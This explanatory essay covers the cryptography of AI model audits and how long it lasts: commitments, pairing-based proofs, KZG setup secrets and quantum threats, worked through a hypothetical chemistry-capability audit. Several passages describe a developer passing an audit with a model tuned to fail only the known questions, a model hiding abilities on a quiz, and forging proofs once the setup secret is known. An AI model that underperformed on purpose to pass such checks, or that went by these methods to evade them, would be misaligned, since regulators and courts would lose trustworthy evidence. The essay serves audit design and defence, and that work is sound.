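# How long the cryptography behind AI model audits will hold

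## What a cryptographic audit of an AI model leaves on file

In a cryptographic audit of an AI model, the developer proves facts about the model, or lets an outsider test it, without revealing its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Afterwards, the parties keep an audit record, which contains commitments, proofs, ciphertexts, signatures and time-stamps, along with the statement they support. The security of nearly all these items depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but nobody has proved to be. A large quantum computer would solve some of these problems, and a new algorithm might solve others. Either could arrive while courts or regulators still rely on the record.

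### Why the weights stay with the developer

A developer who hands over a copy of a model's weights has no way of getting it back. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute developers' reluctance to share weights to intellectual property. The other reason is security. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those who sign it promise to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access (Commitment 6 on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

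The same Code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This can include access to a model's activations and gradients (numbers from inside the model as it runs or learns) and its chains of thought. Evaluators want this access because tests from outside the model can miss dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (send questions, read answers), grey-box (see some of the internals) and white-box (see everything, and retrain the model if needed). Deeper access helps evaluators miss fewer dangers, but it also reveals more about the model. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, a grey-box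 output, can let an evaluator work out details of its architecture.

In practice, outsiders often get little access and little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They list secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs among the tools that might widen access, but warn that both probably have to become more efficient on large computations first. A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor, and a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

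### One audit, from 2026 to 2036

In a hypothetical case from 2026, a regulator worries that a developer's new model could help somebody make a chemical weapon. The developer says the model correctly answers at most 30% of four-option questions about hazardous chemistry, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The audit starts with a commitment, a short value that fixes a hidden object so that its owner can reveal it or prove things about it later. The developer feeds the weights *h* and a fresh random string *ρ* into a public algorithm to compute *com* = Commit(*h*; *ρ*), then signs *com* and sends it to the auditor. The auditor waits for the commitment before drawing 10,000 questions at random from a large unpublished pool and sending them to the developer. The developer runs the model on them and produces a SNARK, a short non-interactive proof that someone carried out a computation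 correctly. Because the proof is non-interactive, it is a single file that anyone can check later without the developer's help. Checking it is much faster than repeating the computation.

Peng and colleagues describe the proof system as three algorithms. Key generation turns the computation into a proving key and a verification key, both public. The prover combines the proving key, some public inputs *x* and a secret witness *w* into a proof *π*. The verifier takes the verification key, *x* and *π*, and accepts or rejects. In the chemistry audit, *x* contains the commitment *com*, the questions with their correct answers, and the 30% ceiling, while *w* is the pair (*h*, *ρ*). The developer therefore proves that it knows weights *h* and a string *ρ* such that Commit(*h*; *ρ*) = *com*, and that *h* answers at most 30% of these 10,000 questions correctly.

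The closest published system is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from Peking University, which follows the same order as the invented audit. The trainer commits, the auditor picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the score. For sequences of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Verification took under half a second. These times come from benchmarks of individual operators and exclude any work outside them. If each of the 10,000 questions needed its own proof at the 13-billion speed, the developer would need about fifteen days of continuous proving, and frontier models are much larger. The invented audit is therefore ahead of current practice, but not implausibly far.

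A low score on a quiz doesn't rule out an ability, since a model may be able to do more than it shows when asked plainly. The developer therefore also sends an evaluator the weights under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The evaluator runs further tests on the model without being able to read it, and the developer decrypts the results. In their comparison of techniques, Peng and colleagues rate homomorphic encryption as providing no verification. Someone would have to prove separately that the encrypted weights are the committed ones and that the developer reported the decrypted results honestly.

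If something goes wrong, a court or regulator could reopen the audit file ten years later, because several record-keeping duties last at least that long. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep detailed records of their safety and risk work for at least ten years. Under the wording in ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, they also keep earlier versions of the model's documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The AI Act sets the same period for high-risk AI systems, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when that duty begins. These duties aren't specific to cryptography, but an audit proof would naturally be among the records they cover.

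| What exists in 2036 | What it consists of | Who has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A short value that fixes the 2026 weights | Auditor, regulator, perhaps the public |
| Proof, public inputs and verification key | Everything a stranger needs to check the 30% claim again | Auditor, regulator, perhaps the public |
| Ciphertexts | The entire model, encrypted, and the encrypted test results | The evaluator |
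| Signatures and time-stamps | Evidence of who issued each item, and that it existed by a certain date | Anyone who holds the items |
| Recorded network traffic | Whatever passed between the parties, under the connection's own encryption | Anyone who tapped the line |

The proof rows match what a bank gives its auditor in a worked example about credit-risk scores from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025). The bank provides a verification key and a proof. The proof's public inputs include a commitment to the model and one hash value that represents the whole list of approved inputs.

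The last row covers copies that nobody in the audit meant to keep. An eavesdropper can record ciphertexts in 2026 and decrypt them once the encryption can be broken, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In this audit, the weights have two layers of encryption, because they are sent as homomorphic ciphertexts over an ordinary encrypted connection. Someone who breaks only the connection's encryption gets weights that are still encrypted. Emails, test reports and access credentials are protected only by the connection's encryption. A regulator can order the evaluator to delete its copy, but it can't give that order to an eavesdropper it doesn't know about.

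### Who each guarantee protects

A commitment should be hiding and binding. Hiding means that it reveals nothing about its content. This protects the developer, because strangers can study the filed commitment for as long as they like. Binding means that the developer cannot open the commitment to different content, which protects the auditor and later the court. Without binding, a developer in trouble in 2036 could produce a second, harmless set of weights that matches the old commitment and swear that these were the original weights.

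Soundness, the guarantee that nobody can produce an acceptable proof of a false statement, also protects the auditor. Audit systems usually need a slightly stronger version, knowledge soundness, which guarantees that whoever makes an acceptable proof possesses weights that fit the statement. Zero-knowledge protects the developer by guaranteeing that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement.

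A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) presents a system for proving that a language model produced a given output. The proofs are 106 to 477 MiB, and a single processor core can check one in 19 to 56 seconds. They expose values from inside the computation, and every new proof reopens the same committed weights. A company that used the system for a closed model would in effect publish the model, so *Sable* as it stands is only for open-weight models.

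A break of binding or soundness lets the developer lie, while a break of hiding, zero-knowledge or encryption exposes the developer's model to others. A later discovery can't make the chemistry claim false if it was true in 2026, though it may leave a judge unable to tell whether it was. But a decryption method found in 2036 would open a ciphertext from 2026 as easily as one made that day.

### Feasible attackers and unlimited ones

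Some of these guarantees are unconditional, which means that they hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing time. The standard example is the one-time pad, which adds to a secret message a random string of the same length that is never reused. Every message of that length remains as likely as it was before, so computing power doesn't help an attacker. Other guarantees are computational, which means that the information is there but extracting it would take too long. For example, the value *g*^*x* in a suitable group determines *x* (up to multiples of the group's size), but no one knows how to find *x* from *g* and *g*^*x* on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. This is the discrete-logarithm problem. The belief that no feasible computation solves it is a hardness assumption, and a computational guarantee lasts as long as the assumption it depends on.

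The type of guarantee depends on the construction. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues note in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that most practical commitment schemes are only computationally binding, so a developer with unlimited computing power could cheat.

Designers state the strength of a computational guarantee in bits. "128-bit security" means that the best known attack needs about 2^128 basic operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would need about ten trillion years. The figure covers only attacks published so far and, unless the designer specifies otherwise, only those run on classical computers. Elliptic-curve keys are typically 256 bits long because the best classical attack takes roughly the square root of the number of group elements, and the square root of 2^256 is 2^128.

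A quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and factor large numbers efficiently with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which finds the hidden period of a function. Given *g* and *h* = *g*^*x*, the function *f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*^*a* · *h*^*b* keeps the same value when *a* goes up by *x* and *b* goes down by 1, so finding that repeating shift reveals *x*. To factor a number *N*, the algorithm finds the period of the powers of a random base modulo *N*, which usually yields a factor after a few tries. The work grows only polynomially with the length of the key, so longer keys are a poor defence. Elliptic-curve and RSA signatures would no longer be secure, nor would key exchanges built on the same problems. Pairing-based proofs, which are SNARKs that the verifier checks with a special operation on elliptic curves, would lose their soundness.

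Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm is weaker and more general. It searches *M* possibilities in about √*M* steps, so finding an input that produces a given 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that no known quantum algorithm breaks collision-resistant hash functions faster than brute force. That is slightly too strong as a general claim about hashes, since Grover's algorithm does speed up the search for an input, but a designer can compensate with longer outputs. The algorithm's steps also have to run one after another, and using a hundred machines makes the search only ten times faster. Most lattice encryption relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector from linear equations with small random errors. The best known quantum attacks on lattice problems such as LWE take exponential time, though nobody has proved that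 a better attack is impossible.

For their bank, Scaramuzza and colleagues accept a proof system that Shor's algorithm would break. They reason that the proof matters for five to ten years and that capable quantum computers are further off than that. This is defensible for a proof, although a file reopened after ten years is already at the end of that period. The same risk would be much harder to defend for the evaluator's ciphertexts, which need to stay unreadable for as long as anyone would want the weights.

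### The record supports only the statement proved

If every assumption holds until 2036, the cryptography lets the court be sure only that certain committed weights scored at most 30% on certain questions. The proof covers a converted copy of the model with rounded numbers, and Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error in that copy at up to one part in a thousand. The proof does not cover the service that customers used. A developer could keep committing to the audited files while running others in production, so someone also has to check the running system to rule that out.

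A subtler gap arises when the developer knows the test questions before committing to a model. In July 2026 Luck and colleagues showed that such a developer can commit to a model that passes a certified audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scores under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The proofs were sound and the commitments binding, so the attack did not break any cryptography.

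Their main illustration is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. The insurer takes the audit cases with their true labels, surrounds each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny", and correctly trains a decision tree on all of this data. The tree is right on every audit case and denies nearly every other claim. Luck and colleagues prove that this always works for fully grown decision trees, which approve a claim only if it lies within a tiny distance of an audit case. To push accuracy as low as possible in their experiments, they gave the altered copies the wrong label and flipped the labels in the rest of the training data. A proof of correct training would not have exposed the trick, because the training was correct. Comparing the training data with the audit data by a standard statistical test did not help either, since the cheater can add copies of the audit data until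 the two datasets look alike.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns decision trees on tabular data. The results for neural networks are preliminary and show a smaller gap. On one employment dataset, the average was 88.82% on audit data and 69.83% on held-out data. Such networks are quite different from language models. Still, a developer who had seen the 10,000 chemistry questions in advance could presumably fine-tune the model to get them wrong, and the proof of a low score would be valid. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them only if the auditor uses public test data.

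Their remedy is to commit, then sample, then prove, as in the chemistry audit. If the auditor draws *n* independent samples after the commitment, the chance that the measured rate misses the true rate by *δ* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nδ*²). With 10,000 questions and *δ* = 0.02, that chance is less than one in a thousand. A proved score of at most 30% is then evidence that the true rate on the whole pool of questions is below 32%. It is not evidence about other kinds of questions, or about what the model could do after someone retrained it.

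The court in 2036 will therefore want to know when the developer committed and when it first saw the questions. The proof doesn't show either date, so the court must rely on the signatures and time-stamps, which depend on their own assumptions. The auditor also cannot reuse those 10,000 questions, because the developer has now seen them, and a 2027 model could pass the same test because it was trained on them.

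## Commitments to a model: why hiding and binding cannot both be unconditional

Everything else in the chemistry audit's file refers to the commitment. The proof is about the weights behind *com*, the developer's signature is on *com*, and anyone who doubts the evaluator's ciphertexts has to compare them with *com*. Customers may need it too. Luck and colleagues describe a service in which the company proves to each customer, in zero knowledge, that an answer came from the committed model, so that it can't pass the audit with one model and sell another. Ciphertexts only have to keep a secret and signatures only have to identify a signer, but the commitment has to keep the weights secret for as long as they are worth stealing and establish which model the auditor tested for as long as anyone might ask.

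No commitment that one party simply sends to another can do both unconditionally.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose the developer publishes *com* = Commit(*W*; *ρ*), where *W* is the audited weights. For any other weights *W′*, such as those of a harmless model, either some string *ρ′* gives Commit(*W′*; *ρ′*) = *com* or no string does.

If no string opens *com* as *W′*, an observer with unlimited computing time can try every string and conclude that the committed weights are not *W′*. The observer has then learned something about the weights, so the hiding isn't unconditional. If such a string exists, a developer with unlimited time can find it by the same search and open *com* as *W′*, so the binding isn't unconditional.

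Damgård and Nielsen (2008) give this argument in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* and add that longer conversations don't help, because each party still sees everything the other sends. Tolerating a tiny leak doesn't help either. Suppose no test can tell commitments to *W* from commitments to *W′* with an advantage of more than *ε*. One test is whether a commitment has any opening to *W′*. Every commitment to *W′* passes, so at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the commitments to *W* must also pass, and a developer with unlimited computing power can cheat on all of those. Dominique Unruh notes in *Collapse-binding quantum commitments without random oracles* that exchanging quantum states doesn't get around the limit either.

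Damgård and Nielsen allow exceptions to this rule when the channel is noisy or more than two parties take part. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights with a one-time pad, then give the pad to one archive and the encrypted weights to another. Neither archive learns anything about the weights alone, but the two pieces together determine them. This works only if the archives never combine their pieces and never alter them, so it replaces a mathematical assumption with trust in two organisations.

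A commitment much shorter than the model cannot be unconditionally binding. A 256-bit commitment has 2^256 possible values, while a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights has 2^208,000,000,000. Many different models must therefore share a commitment, and only the difficulty of finding them stops a developer from swapping one for another. For unconditional binding, the auditor would have to store something roughly as large as the model.

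### Pedersen commitments hide forever

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) describes the best-known commitment with unconditional hiding. It uses a group with a prime number *q* of elements and two public elements *g* and *h*, chosen so that nobody knows the exponent that turns *g* into *h*. To commit to a number *m*, the developer picks *r* at random from 0 to *q* − 1 and publishes *C* = *g*^*m* · *h*^*r*. To open the commitment, the developer reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *C*. For a whole model, *m* can be a hash of the weights file, or the developer can use a separate public element for each weight and multiply all the powers together.

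In a toy group with *q* = 101, exponents wrap around at 101. If *h* = *g*^7, the audited model is *m* = 20 and the random number is *r* = 5, then the exponent of *C* is 20 + 7 × 5 = 55.

An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms learns the 55 and the 7, which give only the equation *m* + 7*r* = 55 modulo 101. For every *m* from 0 to 100, exactly one *r* solves it, and the developer was equally likely to pick any *r*. The attacker therefore learns nothing new about the model, even with unlimited computing power.

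A developer who knows the exponent, 7, can use the same equation to lie. To claim that the model was *m* = 33, the developer needs 7*r* = 22 modulo 101, and *r* = 32 works because 7 × 32 = 224 = 2 × 101 + 22. Pedersen proves that cheating is at least as hard as finding the exponent, since anyone with two different openings can calculate it. In this example, the models differ by 20 − 33 = −13 and the random numbers by 32 − 5 = 27, and −13 divided by 27 is 7 modulo 101.

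In 2036, a developer with a quantum computer could therefore tell the court that the auditor had tested model 33, hand over *r* = 32, and pass the check. The old proof would slightly limit which model the developer could substitute, because the court could run model 33 on the same questions. But a weaker model from the developer's archive would probably pass that test.

An outsider who computes 55 and 7 from the public values can also open *C* as *m* = 50 with *r* = 44, without having seen the real weights. A rival could then publish a fabricated "leaked model" that fits the commitment, and an honest developer could no longer use the commitment to show that its own opening is the true one.

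While discrete logarithms remain hard to compute, binding depends on who chose *h*. A developer who chose the exponent 7 could cheat in 2026 with a pocket calculator. Pedersen suggests a trusted centre or a joint coin-flipping procedure, and Damgård and Nielsen have the receiver, here the auditor, generate the public values. Designers can also derive *h* by hashing a public phrase, so that nobody chooses the exponent. None of these precautions works against someone who can calculate the exponent from *h*.

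### ElGamal commitments bind forever

Adding one number to the record reverses the guarantees. If the developer publishes *g*^*r* alongside *g*^*m* · *h*^*r*, the pair is an ElGamal ciphertext. The first number fixes *r*, and the second then fixes *m*, so even a developer with unlimited computing power can't open the pair in two ways.

In the toy example, the file now contains *g*^5 and *g*^55. Someone who has worked out the 7 can raise *g*^5 to the seventh power to get *g*^35, then divide *g*^55 by that to get *g*^20. They can therefore read the model using the same exponent that made it possible to replace the model in Pedersen's scheme. Damgård and Nielsen point out that any secure public-key encryption can serve as a commitment in this way, provided the receiver can check that the key is valid.

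Payment systems have used both kinds of commitment. Alimi (2021), in *On the Use of Pedersen Commitments for Confidential Payments*, discusses Zether, a protocol that hides transaction amounts with ElGamal encryption. In a currency, whoever breaks the binding can create money. Ruffing and Malavolta (2017), in *Switch Commitments*, therefore proposed commitments that users could switch to lasting binding if quantum computers became a threat. The priorities are different in an audit, because a court that can't rely on a commitment may still have emails, backups and witnesses, but stolen weights can't be made secret again. Unruh similarly argues for unconditional hiding in general, because data usually has to stay private long after a protocol ends and nobody can foresee what technology will exist by then.

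ElGamal commitments are also large. With 32-byte group elements and a separate pair for each weight, a commitment to a 13-billion-parameter model would be about 830 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for the model at 16 bits per weight. It would also be a complete encrypted copy of the model that strangers could download. The developer could encrypt only a short hash of the weights, but then binding would depend on the hash function.

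A developer who wants unconditional binding, with hiding that Shor's algorithm does not threaten, can use lattice-based commitments. *A Black-Box Approach to Post-Quantum Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (2020) notes that perfectly binding commitments exist if the lattice problem learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers. Their hiding would last as long as that assumption holds.

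### Hash commitments and the cost of a collision

The simplest commitment is *com* = SHA-256(*ρ*, *W*), the hash of a random string *ρ*, called a salt, and the weights *W*. Hiding and binding are both computational here, meaning that they hold only against attackers with limited computing power. With a 128-bit salt, an unlimited attacker could break hiding by trying every salt with every candidate model, because a wrong candidate would match with a probability of only about 2^−128. But nobody knows of an efficient quantum attack on either guarantee.

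Without the salt, the commitment doesn't hide its content even from an ordinary computer. *Switch Commitments*, part of the documentation of the cryptocurrency Grin, gives the example of a guessing game in which Alice publishes a hash of her secret number. Unless she adds something random, Bob can hash every possible number and compare. Nobody can guess billions of weights, so an unsalted hash wouldn't reveal a frontier model to someone starting from nothing, but it would let anyone confirm a guess. A buyer of stolen weights could check that they were genuine, and a competitor could check whether a "proprietary" model was an open-weight model under a new name. An attacker who knew all but two of a small model's 16-bit parameters would need at most about four billion guesses to find the rest, which is little work for a graphics card.

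The developer must keep the salt as carefully as the weights, because it cannot honestly open the commitment without it. Binding also doesn't force anyone to open a commitment. A developer in trouble might destroy the salt or claim to have lost it, so the regulator has to require developers to keep it.

A developer could cheat on binding by finding a collision, two different inputs with the same hash, before the audit. On ordinary computers this takes about 2^128 evaluations of SHA-256, because 2^128 outputs form about 2^255 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2^−256. A quantum algorithm that Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp published in 1997 needs only about 2^85 evaluations. It stores the hashes of 2^85 inputs, then uses Grover's algorithm to search for a new input that matches any of them. About one input in 2^171 does, and Grover's algorithm finds one in about the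 square root of that many evaluations, or roughly 2^85.

The low number is misleading, since the table would take up more than 10^27 bytes and the quantum computer would have to look up entries in superposition. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that ordinary processors searching in parallel do at least as well once the hardware is counted. In 2017, André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher found a quantum algorithm that needs far less memory but takes about 2^102 steps.

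A developer who commits honestly in 2026 and decides to lie in 2036 must find a second input for a hash that is already on file. This is harder than finding a collision, because the developer can no longer choose both inputs. Even with Grover's algorithm, it takes about 2^128 steps, or somewhat fewer for very long files. So if someone discovers a fast way to find SHA-256 collisions in 2036, the 2026 commitment still identifies the model, unless the developer already knew the method in 2026. Pedersen commitments have no such protection, because a single discrete logarithm is enough to open every commitment ever made with the same *g* and *h* to a different value.

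The difference matters most for a commitment that stays closed until after quantum computers can compute discrete logarithms. Suppose that becomes possible in 2034 and the court orders the developer to open the commitment in 2036. A Pedersen opening is then little better evidence than the developer's word. An ElGamal opening is conclusive, but anyone with the file and a quantum computer could have read the content from 2034 onward. A salted hash still identifies the model and hides it from everyone except the court.

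### When the committer has a quantum computer

Binding usually means that no feasible algorithm can produce a commitment together with two different openings. This is enough for ordinary computers, because anyone with a program that could open *com* to any message on request could save a copy of the program's state, make two requests, and get two openings. This argument fails for quantum computers, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and using it may destroy it.

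*Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh, 2014) constructs a commitment that meets the usual definition of binding but still lets the sender cheat. The sender keeps a quantum state and can later use it to open the commitment to any message. This works only once, because opening uses up the state, but once would be enough to mislead a court. The construction relies on an oracle, an imaginary black box that everyone can query, so it exposes a weakness in the definition but doesn't break any commitment in use.

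Unruh (2015), in *Computationally binding quantum commitments*, proposed a stronger definition called collapse-binding. The cheat sends an ordinary value *com* and a quantum superposition of messages, together with valid openings for them. A referee either measures the message, which collapses the superposition to a single message, or leaves it alone, and then returns everything to the cheat. The commitment is collapse-binding if no feasible quantum cheat can tell whether the referee measured the message. The measurement would change nothing if *com* had only one possible message, and the definition requires *com* to behave as if it did. The commitment in the 2014 attack does not meet this definition, because a measurement would ruin the state that the cheat needs and the cheat would notice.

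Cryptographers have largely adopted this definition. *Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction* (2026) calls it the standard notion of computational binding against quantum attackers. *On the Necessity of Collapsing for Post-Quantum and Quantum Commitments* presents a protocol that is secure against quantum attackers exactly when its commitment is collapse-binding, so at least some applications need the full strength of the definition.

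It is not certain that hash commitments meet this requirement. Unruh shows, again with an oracle, that standard constructions from collision-resistant hash functions can fail. He therefore defines a stronger property, "collapsing", which is sufficient. An ideal random function is collapsing. SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, applies a small compression function to one block of data after another, and it is collapsing if that compression function is. *Classical Proofs for the Quantum Collapsing Property of Classical Hash Functions* describes this as heuristic evidence.

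*Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (Zhandry, 2017) shows that, subject to some technical conditions, a commitment that met the old definition but failed the new one could be used to build public-key quantum money, meaning banknotes that anyone can check and nobody can copy. Cryptographers have found such money very hard to construct, so it would be surprising if SHA-256 commitments failed the new definition.

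This problem hardly arises in the chemistry audit, because a developer without a quantum computer in 2026 can't keep a quantum state from the day of the audit. It keeps ordinary data, which it can copy, so if it could open the commitment to any model it chose in 2036, it could also open it to two different models. The usual definition of binding is therefore enough, as long as it covers quantum algorithms. Collapse-binding matters for developers who have quantum computers when they commit, including any who renew an old commitment in the 2030s.

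*A Black-Box Approach* notes that collapsing hash functions also give commitments that are collapse-binding and that hide their content, up to a negligible leak, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. This combination probably suits an audit best. The developer hashes a random string several times longer than the hash. The published hash can reveal only a small part of that string, and the remaining randomness masks the message, which can be a short hash of the weights. The weights then stay hidden even if the hash function is broken, and the binding doesn't depend on discrete logarithms.

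### What audit systems commit to

Published systems use different commitment schemes, and some leave the choice open. The commit-sample-prove template of Luck and colleagues works with any commitment that is hiding and binding. Among the schemes they reviewed, Zhang and colleagues' proofs about decision trees use a commitment algorithm designed for trees.

Scaramuzza and colleagues compute a value H(*M*) from a bundle of files, which for a neural network contains the compiled circuit, the converted weights and some lookup tables. They write H(*M*) as a function of these files alone, without a salt. Everyone who receives a proof also receives H(*M*) and can use it to confirm guesses about the model. This is a practical concern because one of their test models has only 110 parameters. Adding a salt would fix the problem with almost no extra work.

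Rounding creates another problem, because many different deployed models round to the same audited one. If the conversion turns 16-bit weights into 8-bit weights, an average of 256 originals share each rounded value, so a model with a billion weights has about 256^1,000,000,000 possible originals that match a single commitment. A developer could hand over any of them in 2036 without breaking the hash function. Most would behave almost identically, but a developer could search for weights that are harmless after rounding and dangerous before it.

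An honest developer can also run into trouble. If it kept only the original weights, it would have to repeat the conversion exactly, with the same software version and calibration data, to reproduce the hash. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that just recompiling the model changes H(*M*) and invalidates all earlier proofs. Where rounding matters, they suggest finer rounding or a separate proof that the error stays within a limit. The developer could also commit to the original file and prove that the audited weights are its rounded version, so the court would have only one original to consider.

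In the bank example, H(*M*) is an input to a proof made with the toolkit ezkl. The proof contains commitments of a different kind, to polynomials that encode the computation, and these depend on discrete logarithms. The bank's record can therefore still identify the model after Shor's algorithm has made the proof forgeable.

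## Pairing-based proofs: what can be forged and what stays hidden

The proof in the bank's file is convincing only because the prover had to commit to certain polynomials before learning where the verifier would test them. Shor's algorithm would make it possible to change the polynomials afterwards and so pass the test with a false statement. It would not let anyone recover the weights from an old proof, unless the developer's tool had left out some of the necessary randomness.

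### From a neural network to polynomial equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the developer first rounds the model's weights. Most of a neural network's computation is then addition and multiplication. But for functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a precomputed table. Peng and colleagues describe the usual design for a test like the chemistry audit, in which the same computation also hashes the secret weights and compares the hash with the public commitment.

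Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 5 and receives the inputs 4 and 2. It computes 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. The developer writes the multiplications in a table and labels the rows with two values of *X*, 1 and −1 (which is 100 modulo 101).

| *X* | Weight | Input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The developer then finds, for each column, a polynomial that passes through its values: *A*(*X*) = 4 − *X* for the weights, *B*(*X*) = 3 + *X* for the inputs and *C*(*X*) = 11 + *X* for the products. Both multiplications are correct exactly when *A* · *B* − *C* is zero at 1 and at −1, so that *X*² − 1 divides it without remainder. Here *A* · *B* − *C* = −(*X*² − 1), so the quotient *Q* is −1. If a product in the table were wrong, the division would leave a remainder.

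The method is the same for a real model, which needs millions of rows. For *n* rows, the divisor becomes *X*^*n* − 1. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses this method for several of the building blocks it combines into proofs about language and image models. For example, to show that every entry *f* in a column is 0 or 1, the prover shows that *f* · (1 − *f*) is zero on every row.

The verifier checks the division at a random point, such as 7. It asks the prover for the four values there: *A*(7) = −3, *B*(7) = 10, *C*(7) = 18 and *Q*(7) = −1. It then checks that −3 × 10 − 18 equals −1 × (7² − 1), and both are −48. If the table contained an error, the two sides would be different polynomials, which can agree at no more points than their degree. With millions of rows and about 2^254 possible points, a random point will practically never be one where they agree. To make the proof non-interactive,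 the prover derives the point by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

A prover who knew the point in advance could invent four numbers that satisfy the equation. The prover must therefore commit to *A*, *B*, *C* and *Q* before learning the point, using a commitment that later lets it prove their values at any point.

### The KZG commitment

Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published the most popular scheme for this in 2010. Its setup uses a random number *τ* that nobody should know. The public parameters are *g*, *g*^*τ*, *g*^(*τ*²) and so on, up to the highest degree anyone will need.

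Suppose *τ* = 10 and exponents again wrap around at 101. The public powers are *g*^1, *g*^10 and *g*^100. To commit to *f*(*X*) = 3*X*² + 2*X* + 7, the developer combines them as (*g*^100)³ · (*g*^10)² · *g*^7. The exponent is *f*(10) = 327, or 24 modulo 101, so the developer has calculated *g*^*f*(*τ*) without knowing *τ*.

Now the developer wants to prove that *f*(2) = 23. Since *f*(*X*) − 23 is zero at *X* = 2, it is divisible by *X* − 2, and the quotient is 3*X* + 8. The opening proof is a commitment to this quotient, (*g*^10)³ · *g*^8 = *g*^38.

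The verifier has to check that the quotient times *X* − 2 equals *f*(*X*) − 23 at the secret point *τ*. This means multiplying two exponents that it can't see, which a pairing makes possible. A pairing takes an element from each of two groups and produces an element of a third, so that *e*(*g*^*a*, *g*₂^*b*) = *e*(*g*, *g*₂)^(*ab*), where *g*₂ is a fixed element of the second group. Here the exponent for the product is 38 × (10 − 2) = 304, which is 1 modulo 101. The exponent for *f*(*τ*) − 23 is 24 − 23 = 1, so the two sides match and the verifier accepts.

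A cheat who wants to claim that *f*(2) = 50 can't use the same recipe, because dividing *f*(*X*) − 50 by *X* − 2 leaves a remainder of −27. To make up for the remainder, the cheat would have to produce *g*^(1/(*τ* − 2)) from the public powers. Chen and colleagues identify the assumption that nobody can do this as the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption. It is stronger than the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so an attack could in principle break KZG without computing one. They add that security proofs often also assume an idealised attacker that has to show how it built each group element from the public ones.

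Because anyone who knows *τ* can forge proofs, several people usually create it together. In the example, one participant could pick 3 and publish *g*^3 and *g*^9. Another could pick 37 and raise these to the powers 37 and 37², which gives *g*^10 and *g*^100, because 3 × 37 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101. In the much larger mathematical groups used in practice, neither participant could work out *τ* alone, and it stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their number. Ethereum's 2023 setup ceremony had more than 140,000 contributions. If the developer in the chemistry audit ran the setup alone, it could forge proofs in 2026 on a laptop.

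### Forging a proof with *τ*

A forger who knows that *τ* = 10 can forge a proof that *f*(2) = 50. The verifier will multiply the proof's exponent by 8 and compare the result with 24 − 50 = −26, which is 75 modulo 101. The forger therefore sends *g*^22, which the verifier accepts because 22 × 8 = 176 = 101 + 75.

The forger doesn't have to know the polynomial, or even the 24. It can divide the published commitment by *g*^50 and take the eighth root, which is easy in a group whose size is known. Someone who has never seen the developer's weights can therefore forge proofs of false claims about them.

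The forger can then prove any statement. It commits to arbitrary polynomials, hashes the commitments to get the test point, makes up values that satisfy all the equations at that point, and uses *τ* to open each commitment to its made-up value. In 2036, the forger could produce a proof that the model behind *com* scored at most 30%, or that it scored at least 90%.

The public parameters include both *g* and *g^τ*, and the discrete logarithm of *g^τ* to the base *g* is *τ*. A quantum computer has to find *τ* only once, whereas it has to break signature keys one at a time. It can compute *τ* offline, and afterwards an ordinary computer can forge proofs for every statement under that setup. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) call this an on-setup attack in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper from Google with co-authors at the Ethereum Foundation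 and Stanford. They point out that the attacker could also sell the secret.

Replacing the setup would protect only proofs made and checked under the new parameters. The chemistry audit's file contains a verification key from 2026, and anyone who checks a proof with that key will accept forgeries as long as the file exists.

### Groth16

Jens Groth's 2016 proof system, known as Groth16, produces even smaller proofs. Each is three group elements, which take up 192 bytes on the curve BLS12-381. Peng and colleagues list this size for ZEN, a compiler that can prove the accuracy of small neural networks. Scaramuzza and colleagues support Groth16 as an alternative to ezkl.

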